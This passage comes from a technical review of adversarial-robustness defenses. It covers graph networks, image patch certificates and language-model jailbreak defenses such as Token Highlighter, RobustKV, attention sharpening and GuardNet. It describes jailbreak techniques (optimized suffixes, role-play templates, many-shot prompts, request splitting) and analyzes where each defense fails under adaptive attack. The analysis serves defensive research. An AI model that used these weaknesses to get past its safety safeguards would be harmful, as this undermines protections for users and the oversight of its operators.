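If fewer than half of the points are corrupt, n − 2m is positive and this ratio shrinks exponentially as the distance p grows. The distance itself grows only linearly, so the corrupt points' contribution to the average goes to zero. If half or more are corrupt, the ratio doesn't shrink and the estimate moves away with the corrupt points. The full proof also covers clean points in different places.

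The theorem establishes that the error has a limit, but Geisler and colleagues did not derive its size. In the simplified case, with six clean points and four corrupt ones, the attacker can move the estimate by at most about 0.1T. The limit is therefore proportional to T, while the breakdown point is the same for every T.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Soft Median, a version that needs less computation because it avoids computing the distance between every pair of neighbors. It takes the ordinary median in each coordinate separately, then weights each point by its distance from that median, again with an exponential. The breakdown point is again about one half, because the coordinate medians stay within bounds as long as most points are clean, and the weight of a distant point falls faster than its distance grows.

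### Reported gains

The 2020 paper measured robustness mainly with certificates. It used randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the graph, so the certificates apply to the vote and not to the network itself. The summary score adds up, over various numbers of edge changes, the share of nodes that the vote classifies correctly and provably still would after that many changes.

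For added edges, the score rose about threefold on Cora ML, a citation graph, from 0.21 for an ordinary graph network to 0.66. On Citeseer, another citation graph, it rose about 5.5-fold, from 0.11 to 0.60. The gain was up to eightfold for nodes with few neighbors. On Cora ML, the network's accuracy without an attack fell from 82.3% to 77.0%.

On average, a correctly classified node in Cora ML was certified against 0.25 added edges before and 0.89 after, which is still less than one edge. At least in the main configuration, greater robustness to changed edges also came with less robustness to changes in the nodes' own features.

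The breakdown point alone is a poor guide to robustness in practice. At a temperature of T = 50, the theorem still applies, but the estimator behaves almost like a mean. Adding the Soft Medoid to an ordinary network at that setting raised the score for added and deleted edges only from 1.84 to 1.86. The best results came from T = 0.2 combined with graph diffusion, a preprocessing step that gives each node more neighbors to average over.

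The Soft Median's main results came from transfer attacks, which were built against an ordinary network and then used on the Soft Median. Changing 10% of the edges in Cora ML this way lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from about 83% to 62–66%, and that of the Soft Median with graph diffusion from 82% to 75–77%. Geisler and colleagues also ran some adaptive attacks and warned that a high breakdown point "does not prove adversarial robustness".

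### The adaptive re-test of graph defenses

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defenses into categories and tested seven, including the Soft Median. Simon Geisler, one of the two lead authors, had also led the work on both robust averages. The researchers chose the seven before running any experiments. They tuned each defense to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy, since several did poorly with their published settings.

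They designed attacks on each defense using full knowledge of how it worked. Where a defense discarded edges below a cutoff, they dropped the cutoff while searching for an attack and restored it for the final measurement. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. On average, this area was 40% smaller under the adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from an undefended network. Almost half of the defenses did worse than a network with no defense.

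The worst result was for SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph before classifying it to filter out an attacker's edges. Its accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% after changes to only 2% of the edges. An adaptive attack by its own developers had done far less damage, so an adaptive attack reported in a paper is not necessarily a strong one. The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, and the first on a defense that removes edges between dissimilar nodes took half an hour.

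The Soft Median did better than most and remained more robust than the ordinary network in some settings, but by less than the 2021 paper had reported. Deleting edges was disproportionately effective against it. For ordinary averages, by contrast, the 2020 paper had found that adding a few outliers did more damage than removing the same number of good edges. A robust average can reduce the damage from added outliers by giving them less weight, but this does not counter deletions because they add no outliers.

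The researchers published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defenses. They stressed that passing it does not replace an adaptive attack, since SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed against it. *GPromptShield* (2026), which presents a newer graph defense, still uses the collection in its evaluation, with about 2,700 graphs and changes to up to 15% of the edges. The 2025 re-test of twelve language-model defenses again found high reported robustness followed by failure under adaptive attacks.

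### Why robust averages did not protect the network

The breakdown theorem is correct, and none of these attacks contradicts it. It limits the error of one average when a minority of the values are corrupt, however large those values are. It doesn't guarantee that the classification stays the same, and the attacks exploited this.

Suppose a node and its four neighbors each have the single number +1 as their vector, and the node's class depends on the sign of the average of its own vector and its neighbors'. An attacker connects the node to others with the value −1. After four such edges, the mean has fallen to 0.11, while the Soft Medoid with T = 1 is still at 0.80. Both are exactly 0 after five edges and negative after six. The Soft Medoid moves less over the first four edges, but the attacker needs the same number of edges to flip the decision.

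If the added neighbors have the value −5 instead, two edges make the mean negative, while the Soft Medoid stays positive until the fifth is added. So robust averaging helps a lot against extreme values, but an attacker who can only change edges has to use existing nodes, many of which have ordinary values.

Nodes also tend to have few neighbors. The average in Cora ML is about four, so a few added edges can make up half of a typical node's inputs. Geisler and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020 and added graph diffusion partly for that reason. Diffusion gives the defense more values to average, but they are no longer independent. Its weights are computed from paths through the graph, so one changed edge can alter the weights of many nodes at once.

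Errors also spread between layers. A new edge changes the averages of the two nodes it connects, and in the next layer the averages of all their neighbors. If each of the two nodes has four other neighbors, the edge affects ten nodes. The vectors that carry the error into the second layer come from genuine neighbors and may be only slightly off, in which case they don't look like outliers and the second robust average barely reduces their weight. To turn a limit on the error in each layer into a limit for the whole network, someone would also have to work out how the errors combine, which the breakdown theorem doesn't cover.

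### PatchGuard and small receptive fields

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) limits the spread of the error by using an image classifier in which a patch can affect only a few of the values that the network averages.

A convolutional network, a common type of image network, computes a grid of local features and combines them into class scores. The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can affect it. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this field measures 483 × 483 pixels, larger than the images, so a small patch lies within the field of most features. In the researchers' tests, a patch covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet images. The share of features that pointed to the wrong class rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%, but some of them had extremely large values, which dominated the average.

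PatchGuard uses networks with much smaller fields. One of them, BagNet-17, has fields of 17 × 17 pixels. Suppose the patch is p pixels wide, the fields are r pixels wide, and neighboring fields start s pixels apart. Along one side of the image, a field overlaps the patch only if it starts at one of p + r − 1 positions. Since the fields start s pixels apart, the patch can touch at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

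features per side, where the brackets mean rounding up. For p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, this is 48/8 = 6, or 36 features in the whole grid. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 26 features per side, so a patch with 2% of the pixels can affect about 5% of the features.

To combine the features safely, PatchGuard uses something like a trimmed mean. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, removes the 6 × 6 window of features with the highest total score, and adds up the rest. PatchGuard then predicts the class with the largest remaining total.

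This limits how much a patch can raise a wrong class's score. Let t be the class's total score outside the attacker's window and e the total inside it. The defense removes the highest-scoring window, whose total e′ is at least e. This leaves t + e − e′, which is at most t. The defense removes the patch's scores if they are large, so the attacker can only keep scores that are too small to have much effect.

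The worst case for the correct class is that the attacker sets every score inside the patch to zero and the defense then removes the highest-scoring remaining window by mistake. A certificate compares the two totals for every possible patch position. If the correct class wins every time, no patch of that size can change the answer. A better search method doesn't help an adaptive attacker, because the proof holds however the attacker chooses the pixels, as long as there is only one patch and it is no larger than the assumed size.

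On ImageNet with a 2% patch, PatchGuard classified 54.6% of unattacked images correctly and had certificates for 26.0%. An earlier defense used the same type of network but clipped the scores instead of masking a window, and its figures were 49.5% and 7.1%. With only ten ImageNet classes, PatchGuard reached 95.0% and 86.7%. The number of predictions the method can protect thus depends heavily on how clearly the correct class wins without an attack.

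### Why attention offers no such limit

In a layer of unrestricted attention, every position can draw on every other, so the receptive field is the whole input. PatchGuard's formula then gives a number at least as large as the number of features, so no feature is guaranteed to be out of the attacker's reach.

This is a practical weakness as well as a gap in the proof. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) studied transformers that process images as a sequence of small squares. They found that a patch can change one token's key so that nearly all queries match it, and most positions then take much of their new vector from that token. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced some of these models' ImageNet accuracy to 0%. A patch of that size covers one square if a model divides a 224-pixel image into squares 16 pixels wide.

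The researchers also used artificial data, in which the attacker controls one token, to examine when this is possible. They asked how much that token must change for 95% of the queries to give it at least 99% of their weight. A smaller change was enough when the matrices that produce queries and keys were larger, when the vectors were longer, and when the inputs' average was further from zero. Training moves models toward these conditions. In the first layer of one image transformer, the largest factor by which the query and key matrices can jointly stretch a vector rose from 0.8 before training to about 61 after it.

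Standard tests can miss the weakness because the softmax obscures the gradient. When one score is much larger than the others, a small change in the scores hardly alters the weights. In the models tested, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the value vectors, so an ordinary attack treats the weights as fixed. The softmax wasn't designed as a defense, but it affects an evaluation the same way an obfuscated gradient does. Lovisotto and colleagues avoided the problem by targeting the scores before the softmax.

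In a language model that generates text, a suffix can't affect the vectors of the request before it, but the last position's receptive field is still the entire prompt.

Scoring short segments of a prompt separately could impose small receptive fields. With segments of 20 tokens starting every 10 tokens, a 200-token prompt has 19 segments, and by PatchGuard's formula a 20-token suffix can overlap at most four of them. But a classifier that receives only 20 tokens at a time would miss any harm that becomes clear only across segments, and splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces has already worked against Anthropic's earlier filters.

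### Masking the input instead

*PatchCleanser* (2021) masks the image before passing it to the classifier, so it doesn't need small receptive fields and works with any classifier, including one based on attention. Its masks are chosen so that every possible patch is covered by at least one of them. The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice.

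The proof relies on at least one mask covering the patch. That masked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier gives every one-mask version the same label, that label must therefore be correct. If the labels differ, the defense applies a second round of masks to each version with a less common label and accepts that label only if it stays the same under every second mask. A wrong label fails this test because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

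*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser's accuracy on ImageNet is 83.9% without an attack, and its certified accuracy is 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 54.6% and 26.0% for PatchGuard. PatchGuard's small receptive fields evidently caused most of its loss in accuracy. PatchCleanser doesn't need small receptive fields, but it has to run the classifier many times, and its proof holds only if the classifier can still recognize the image with two parts missing.

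These certificates apply to the clean image, which a deployed system may never receive. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that existing masking defenses can't certify an image that already contains a successful patch. The classifier mislabels such an image but labels it correctly when a mask covers the patch, and this disagreement rules out a certificate. The defense may still recover the correct label, but the operator has no proof that it did.

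MRCert addresses this by varying the number of masks according to whether the image seems to contain a patch. Its certified accuracy was 35.1% on attacked ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, where the earlier method PatchCURE could certify none. The operator of a prompt filter faces the same difficulty. A certificate for a plainly worded harmful request covers what will happen if someone adds a suffix, but the filter receives the prompt with the suffix already attached.

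## Token Highlighter and RobustKV: weakening the tokens judged suspicious

Token Highlighter and RobustKV both weaken part of a prompt before the model answers, but they target opposite parts. Token Highlighter shrinks the tokens that most affect whether the model agrees to help, which its developers expect to belong to the attack. RobustKV deletes the tokens that receive the least attention, which its developers expect to include the harmful request. Neither defense comes with a certificate, so the case for each depends on test results and on whether weakening a token this way limits its effect.

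### How Token Highlighter chooses and shrinks tokens

Successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin its reply by agreeing to help. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, try to find the tokens responsible for this. Their method first measures how ready the model is to agree. For a prompt with token embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the affirmation loss is

loss = −log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)

where y is the fixed sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The loss is low if the model is likely to reply with that sentence.

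The method then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each embedding and takes the length of that gradient as the token's influence:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

Token Highlighter ranks the tokens by influence, selects the top fraction α, and multiplies their embeddings by a number β between 0 and 1. The model then answers the altered prompt. Hu and colleagues set α to 0.25, so the method shrinks the embeddings of a quarter of the tokens, whether or not the prompt is an attack. They set β to 0.3 for one of their two models and 0.5 for the other.

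All this takes one extra forward pass and one backward pass through the model, which is much less compute than a defense that queries the model dozens of times. The exact wording of y hardly matters, since using two other affirmative phrases changed the average attack success rate by less than half a percentage point.

The idea is close to digital watermarking, which masked the most influential areas of an image and failed against adaptive attacks.

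### Results against six attacks

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna-7B-V1.5 and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, two open-weight models from 2023. They took 100 harmful requests and turned each into a jailbreak in six ways:

- GCG appends an optimized suffix.
- AutoDAN evolves new prompts from handwritten templates.
- PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request until it works.
- Many-shot puts 32 invented dialogues, in which an assistant complies, before the request.
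- AIM is a fixed role-play template.

LLaMA-Guard-2 classified each reply as safe or unsafe. As a control, the researchers shrank randomly chosen tokens instead of the most influential ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last row gives the share of 805 ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of an older model, text-davinci-003.

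| | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, Token Highlighter | Vicuna, random tokens | LLaMA-2, no defense | LLaMA-2, Token Highlighter | LLaMA-2, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87 | 14 | 49 | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| AutoDAN | 89 | 1 | 72 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| PAIR | 48 | 27 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| TAP | 63 | 38 | 55 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Many-shot | 66 | 0 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| AIM | 85 | 5 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
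| Average | 73.0 | 14.2 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 77.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 77.5 |

On Vicuna, the choice of tokens clearly matters, since shrinking random ones left the average attack success rate at 55%. It matters much less on LLaMA-2, where Token Highlighter let through 11 of 600 attacks and random shrinking let through 18. Nearly all of the improvement there came from disturbing the prompt, regardless of which tokens were shrunk. Optimized suffixes were especially fragile, and random shrinking cut their success rate from 50% to 3%.

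The defense did worst against PAIR and TAP, which write a new fluent prompt for each request. On Vicuna, it stopped nearly all AutoDAN and AIM prompts, which are also fluent but rely on templates.

Vicuna's win rate fell by 7.4 points. LLaMA-2's fell by 1.6, which is about the size of the sampling error for 805 prompts. These drops are fairly small, perhaps because the tokens the method selects in ordinary questions carry little of the content. In the published examples, they are mostly words and marks such as "How", "Please" and the question mark. However, win rate does not measure false refusals, and the tests included no harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

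Every other defense in the comparison that kept Vicuna's win rate above 65% left the average attack success rate at 40% or higher. For one of them, Gradient Cuff, the paper's main text gives 24.3%, but the full results table gives 40.8%, which is the correct average of the six attacks.

The results depend heavily on β. The next table gives Vicuna's average attack success rate and AlpacaEval win rate for each setting that Hu and colleagues tried.

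| Share of tokens shrunk (α) | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.2 / 69.8 | 46.3 / 75.1 | 59.7 / 77.2 |
| 0.50 | 8.0 / 58.8 | 33.5 / 73.3 | 54.5 / 75.7 |
| 0.75 | 9.7 / 46.4 | 21.0 / 69.1 | 50.7 / 75.6 |

Halving the embeddings of a quarter of the tokens did not hurt Vicuna's performance on ordinary prompts, but it also had no effect on AutoDAN or AIM, which still succeeded 89% and 88% of the time. Multiplying the embeddings by 0.3 instead stopped almost all attempts with both attacks. An operator would have to find the right multiplier, β, for each model by testing it on known attacks, and a new attack might need a different value.

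### What the adaptive attacks included

Hu and colleagues adapted two of the six attacks to their defense. The adapted GCG ran every candidate prompt through the complete defense, which selected tokens afresh each time, before measuring how well the prompt worked. The adapted TAP gave the attacking language model feedback from the defended model instead of the undefended one.

Adapting GCG raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on LLaMA-2. Adapting TAP raised its rate by 4 points on Vicuna and 1 on LLaMA-2. Both attacks still succeeded much less often on the defended Vicuna than on the undefended one.

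These attacks are adaptive, but they leave a lot out. The GCG search still optimized only for an affirmative reply, so its objective did not reward prompts for keeping the important tokens out of the selected quarter. The selection is also non-differentiable, which is a known source of obfuscated gradients. The gradient can show how to change a token once the selection is fixed, but not how that change would alter the selection. The search could account for that effect only by trying candidates, and the published algorithm has no smooth approximation of the selection to guide it.

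The adapted TAP is an even weaker test of whether the defense depends on secrecy, because its published algorithm only swaps the target model and has no step that gives the attacking model information about how the defense works. Hu and colleagues did not adapt AutoDAN, PAIR, many-shot or AIM. SVD-GCN, the graph defense, also withstood its developers' adaptive attack before outsiders found a much stronger one.

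### Why a gradient norm can miss the important token

The gradient norm measures how fast the model's readiness to agree changes when a token's embedding moves very slightly. It is close to what robust statistics calls local-shift sensitivity, applied to one token in one prompt. The defense then makes a large change to the embedding, which can have a very different effect than a small one would.

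Suppose two tokens contribute separately to the log-probability of an affirmative reply. Token A contributes 5 × tanh(u), where tanh is a curve that flattens out at 1, and token B contributes 0.5 × v. If u is 3 and v is 0.2, A contributes 4.98 and B only 0.10. But A's curve is nearly flat at that point, so its gradient is 0.05, while B's is 0.5. The method therefore scores B ten times higher than A, although removing A would lower the log-probability about fifty times as much.

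Attention can produce this kind of saturation, as Lovisotto and colleagues found in image transformers. Saturation that affects all tokens equally is harmless here, because the method uses only the tokens' ranking.

A gradient's norm also has no sign, so a word that makes the model less likely to agree, such as the name of a weapon, can have as large a norm as a word that makes it more likely. Shrinking the first kind of word would weaken the evidence that leads to a refusal. This did not happen in the published GCG examples, where all the selected tokens were in the suffix, but the formula allows it. The dot product of each embedding and its gradient would give a signed estimate of the effect of shrinking that token, though the estimate would still be local and could still miss token A.

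The fixed share α is another limitation. If a prompt has a request of 20 tokens and a suffix of 60, the method shrinks 20 tokens, so at least 40 tokens of the suffix keep their full embeddings. A trimmed mean has the same problem when the corrupt values outnumber the ones it discards. An attack may still fail when the method shrinks only a quarter of its tokens. Many-shot prompts, for example, are very long, yet their success rate on Vicuna fell to zero. But the attacker controls the prompt's length, and an attack that repeats its persuasion in several places could survive the shrinking.

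### What normalization does to a shrunken embedding

Multiplying an embedding by 0.3 seems to remove 70% of the token. In LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, however, the first thing each layer does with a vector is rescale it to a standard size. This step is called RMS normalization. For a vector x whose squared entries have the mean m,

RMSNorm(x) = g × x / √(m + ε)

where g is a set of learned factors, one for each entry, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Shrinking x by β shrinks m by β², so the two changes nearly cancel:

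RMSNorm(βx) = RMSNorm(x) × √((m + ε) / (m + ε/β²))

If ε were zero, the last factor would be exactly 1 for any positive β, so the first attention layer would compute the same query, key and value for the shrunken token as for the original.

How close the factor comes to 1 in practice depends on the size of the embeddings relative to ε:

| m divided by ε | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
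| 1 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Common values of ε are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Developers often initialize embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives an m of 0.0004. At β = 0.3, the factor is then 0.90 for the larger ε and 0.99 for the smaller, so the token shrinks by 1% to 10% at this step instead of 70%. Training changes the embeddings, though, and tokens with unusually small embeddings would shrink more. Hu and colleagues do not report m or ε for their two models, so these figures only indicate the likely scale.

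Shrinking the embedding still has an effect because of the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to its unnormalized input. After the first attention step, a token that began with embedding e has the vector βe + a, where a is the output of attention. Since a has roughly its usual size and βe is smaller than e, the sum points more toward a than it would without the defense. If e and a are equally long and at right angles, the embedding accounts for 50% of the sum's squared length without the defense, 20% at β = 0.5 and 8% at β = 0.3.

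The next normalization restores the whole sum to standard size. Other positions therefore still receive full-sized vectors from the shrunken token, but these carry less of the token's own content and more of its context. Some of the token's own content survives even in the attention output a, because a token can attend to itself. This mechanism fits the sharp change in Vicuna's results between β = 0.5 and β = 0.3, although other explanations are possible.

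Normalization also affects which tokens are selected. If the output of part of a network doesn't depend on the length of its input vector, the gradient through that part is inversely proportional to the length. A token with a short embedding therefore tends to rank higher than one with a long embedding that points the same way. After the defense multiplies an embedding by 0.3, that part of the network becomes about three times as sensitive to small shifts in the embedding.

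So β does not bound how much a token can change the safety decision. Ideally, such a bound would shrink along with β, but the first layer passes on most of the token's effect, and later layers can amplify whatever remains. Even β = 0, which Hu and colleagues treat as equivalent to deleting the token, leaves its position in the prompt. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer fills that position with an average of the earlier tokens' values, and the next normalization brings the result to full size. At β = 0, the filled position no longer depends on which token was there, but it still does at every β that Hu and colleagues used in their tests of the method.

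### RobustKV deletes the least-attended tokens

While a model generates a reply, it stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Deleting a token's entries from the cache prevents the model from attending to that token as it generates the rest of the reply.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustKV*, try to remove the harmful request from the model's key-value cache. They argue that a jailbreak works only if its own tokens receive enough attention, which leaves less for the tokens of the request hidden inside it. RobustKV adds up the attention each token receives across the model's layers and their parallel attention heads, then evicts the 20% of tokens with the lowest totals. If those tokens carry the harmful request, the jailbreak remains but the model no longer has the information it needs to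 give a useful harmful answer. The model is then expected to give a harmless or uninformative reply, but not necessarily a refusal.

As an estimator, RobustKV does the reverse of trimming outliers, because it removes tokens with little influence and keeps those with the most. Suppose the evicted tokens have a share s of the attention at some position, their average value is R, and the average value of the others is K. Eviction changes attention's output from (1 − s)K + sR to K, a shift of s(K − R). If s is 2%, the output moves by only 2% of the distance between the two averages. The weights of the remaining tokens must again add up to one, so RobustKV slightly strengthens the most influential tokens instead of limiting them. It must get its effect from particular heads, or from later points in the reply, where the model would have relied on the request more heavily than the request's overall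 rank suggests.

Jiang and colleagues report that RobustKV countered current jailbreaks and preserved performance on harmless prompts, including short questions and long documents. *MetaDefense* (2025), which presents a competing defense, gives independent results for RobustKV on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. In four tests with ordinary jailbreak prompts, between 0.7% and 5.2% of attacks succeeded.

In the same four tests, attacks succeeded 31.7% to 64.5% of the time after the attacker had fine-tuned the model to be less safe. No prompt defense can be expected to repair such a model, but if eviction reliably removed the request, even a model without its safety training would have nothing harmful to answer. LLaMA-2's own refusals probably accounted for much of RobustKV's earlier success, although fine-tuning may also have changed where the model directs its attention. *MetaDefense* also notes that under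 one attack RobustKV rarely evicted the tokens of the harmful question.

Jiang and colleagues report that RobustKV is robust to adaptive attacks because the attacker faces what they call a dilemma. To keep the request from being evicted, the attacker has to raise the attention it receives. That takes attention away from the jailbreak, so the model is more likely to detect the request and refuse.

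The dilemma is plausible for a short prompt in which the request is clearly separate from the jailbreak. It is weaker if the two overlap, as in a fluent jailbreak, because attention to the persuasive sentences is also attention to the request. RobustKV also evicts a fixed share of tokens, so the request can survive without drawing much attention. In a prompt of 100 tokens, RobustKV evicts 20, and the whole request survives if at least 20 other tokens rank below it.

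Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, make a similar criticism. They point out that an adaptive attacker can manipulate the attention ranks RobustKV relies on, and that harmful requests have been observed to rank low but no mechanism guarantees that they will. A role-play prompt, for example, might direct attention toward the request. They do not test an attack on RobustKV.

Ni and Lao ran a related experiment, and its results are a problem for the idea behind RobustKV. To save memory, many systems discard tokens that receive little attention. Ni and Lao applied one such method, FastKV, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 25% of the tokens. The success rate of jailbreaks written by an attack model called AdvPrompter rose from 44.0% to 50.6%. When the attacker had built the prompts with a different model, the success rate more than doubled, from 29.9% to 63.2%.

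Ni and Lao suggest that eviction removed enough of the harmful request to prevent a refusal, but not enough to prevent a harmful answer. RobustKV may not have the same effect, because FastKV discards far more tokens and at a different stage. Still, deleting part of a request can remove the model's reason to refuse it, and the amount that must be deleted to make the answer useless will vary from prompt to prompt.

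### Where each rule expects the harm

Token Highlighter and RobustKV can rely on the same explanation of how a jailbreak works and still weaken different parts of the prompt. When a harmful request is followed by an optimized suffix, Token Highlighter should shrink the suffix, leaving a request that the model refuses. RobustKV should instead delete the request, so that the model has nothing harmful to answer. Each defense can succeed only if its ranking of tokens separates the request from the suffix.

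If Token Highlighter shrinks the request by mistake, it may weaken the grounds for refusal while leaving the jailbreak at full strength. If RobustKV deletes parts of the jailbreak by mistake, the request remains visible to the model, which may well refuse it, and that is safe. But RobustKV's partial successes are riskier, for the reason Ni and Lao give.

On harmless prompts, Token Highlighter alters the tokens that most affect the model's agreement, whereas RobustKV deletes the tokens that receive the least attention, which are often redundant. RobustKV should therefore do better on ordinary questions. Its advantage is less clear for a long document when the answer depends on one detail that received little attention before the model began to reply.

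### Measurements of attention slipping

RobustKV's premise is that a jailbreak draws attention away from the harmful request. Hu, Chen and Ho, who developed Token Highlighter, later measured this in *Attention Slipping* (2025) on four newer models: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. For each head in each layer, they added up the attention the last prompt token gives to the request, then divided it by the attention the request receives when it stands alone. A ratio of 1 means the jailbreak has not diverted any attention.

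During a GCG attack, the ratios fell on all four models. On Gemma2-9B, the median fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 over the search. Adding tokens would dilute attention by itself, but the suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so length can't explain the fall.

AutoDAN and many-shot prompts have no comparable search path from failure to success, so the researchers took finished jailbreaks and replaced a random 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 0% of the text around the request with a placeholder. The more of the jailbreak they left intact, the more often it succeeded and the less attention the request received.

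Stronger settings of Token Highlighter and of the voting defense SmoothLLM restored attention to the request and lowered the jailbreak success rate. These are correlations, since a stronger jailbreak could both divert attention and cause compliance without the diverted attention causing the compliance.

The measurements only partly support RobustKV's premise, because they compare attention to the request with its earlier level, while RobustKV compares tokens with each other. A request that has lost 70% of its attention could still rank above a fifth of the prompt's tokens. The results also help explain why shrinking influential tokens can work, since weakening the jailbreak may return attention to the request.

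### Attention sharpening

*Attention Slipping* also proposes attention sharpening, a defense that adjusts attention weights directly. It divides the scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax, but keeps the prompt's total share of attention the same. This makes large weights larger and small ones smaller. At T = 0.4, weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01.

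From the standpoint of robust statistics, sharpening attention is a step in the wrong direction because it gives even more weight to whichever token already has the most. An attacker who controls that token gains influence. Hu and colleagues argue that the defense helps in either case. If the sharpened attention falls on the request, the model refuses. If it falls on the jailbreak, the model loses track of the request and answers harmlessly. Because this explanation covers both outcomes, a lower jailbreak success rate doesn't show that attention slipping caused the jailbreaks.

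The researchers compared defenses with a transfer attack, replaying jailbreaks that had succeeded against each undefended model. The table gives the percentage that still worked. The researchers set Token Highlighter's β to 0.5 to match the success rates under attention sharpening.

| Model | Token Highlighter | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 53 |
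| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 47 |
| Gemma2-9B | 25 | 28 |
| Average | 48 | 51 |

The average AlpacaEval win rate was 83.2% without a defense, 82.9% with Token Highlighter and 80.7% with attention sharpening. At these settings, which preserve the quality of ordinary answers, about half of the replayed jailbreaks got through each defense. This is much weaker than the 14.2% that Token Highlighter achieved on Vicuna with a lower β, though the two tests used different attacks and judges. Some of the replayed prompts might also have failed on a second try without a defense, because the models choose their words partly at random.

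In the adaptive test, GCG was run directly against the sharpened models. GCG's average success rate fell from 42% without sharpening to 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Most of the improvement was on the more vulnerable models. The rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B.

However, GCG depends on gradients, and a sharper softmax saturates more often, so obfuscated gradients may account for part of this improvement. A gradient-free search would help test this, but the paper reports adaptive results only for GCG.

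### GuardNet masks tokens with a trained detector

Token Highlighter and RobustKV use quantities that the protected model already computes. *GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) trains separate detectors instead. It represents a prompt as a graph whose edges link neighboring words, grammatically related words, and tokens that attend strongly to each other in a separate language model. One graph network classifies the prompt as an attack or not. If the prompt is classified as an attack, a second network scores each token, and the system replaces tokens that score above a threshold with a neutral placeholder before passing the prompt on.

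The first network is very accurate on the test data, catching 99.6% of jailbreaks generated by a tool called LLM-Fuzzer with no false alarms. The second network found 90.8% of the attack tokens in those prompts, but only 63.5% of the tokens it masked were attack tokens. On the other two datasets, which contain attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions, about 90% of the tokens it masked were attack tokens.

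For training, Forough and colleagues labeled every token that the attack had added or changed as adversarial and every original token as benign. GuardNet thus rests on the same assumption as Token Highlighter, that the harm lies in the attack's additions. Even perfect masking would leave the harmful request in place, and the model would still have to refuse it. The paper doesn't report how often, after masking, the model refused or an attack still worked, and it includes no test against adaptive attacks.

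If the first network is this accurate, blocking the flagged prompts would be simpler than repairing them. Masking is more useful for false alarms, because a user whose harmless prompt is flagged gets an answer to a damaged version of it instead of a refusal. On one of the datasets, about 10% of the flagged prompts were harmless.

### Reweighting the tokens of an image

Some models accept images, which they convert into visual tokens and process together with the text, so an attacker can put a jailbreak in the image. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that gives every visual token a weight between 0 and 1. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026 and has the same first and last authors as *RobustKV*.

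The defense doesn't rank tokens and treat a fixed share. It starts with all weights at 1 and adjusts them in about four gradient steps to minimize

(position on the harmless side of the refusal direction) + λ × (distance from the original activation)

The first term favors weights that make the prompt look as harmful as possible to the model. The second keeps the activation close to its original value, so that ordinary images keep their meaning. The idea is that changing the weights can make an image that hides an attack look much more harmful, but can do so only slightly for an innocent image. The system then applies the weights and can delete the tokens with the lowest weights.

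Because the method measures how each weight affects the model's activation, it accounts for any normalization between the two, which Token Highlighter's fixed β does not. It still gives no bound, since the gradient steps find a good set of weights for one prompt, with no guarantee for others.

On the model LLaVA-Llama2-7B, reweighting cut the success rate of the strongest attack in one benchmark from 56.9% to 15.9%. Another defense, AdaShield, lowered it to 17.6% but hurt performance on ordinary tasks more. With reweighting, the model's score for recognizing things in images stayed at 50.3, while its math score fell from 29.2 to 23.8. The average time per harmless query rose from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds.

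Jiang and colleagues again argue that attackers face a dilemma. Their main adaptive test only approximates an adaptive attack by removing the visual tokens with the highest or lowest weights. The model refused more often without the low-weight tokens and tended to answer harmlessly without the high-weight ones. No attacker searched for an image that would defeat the defense.

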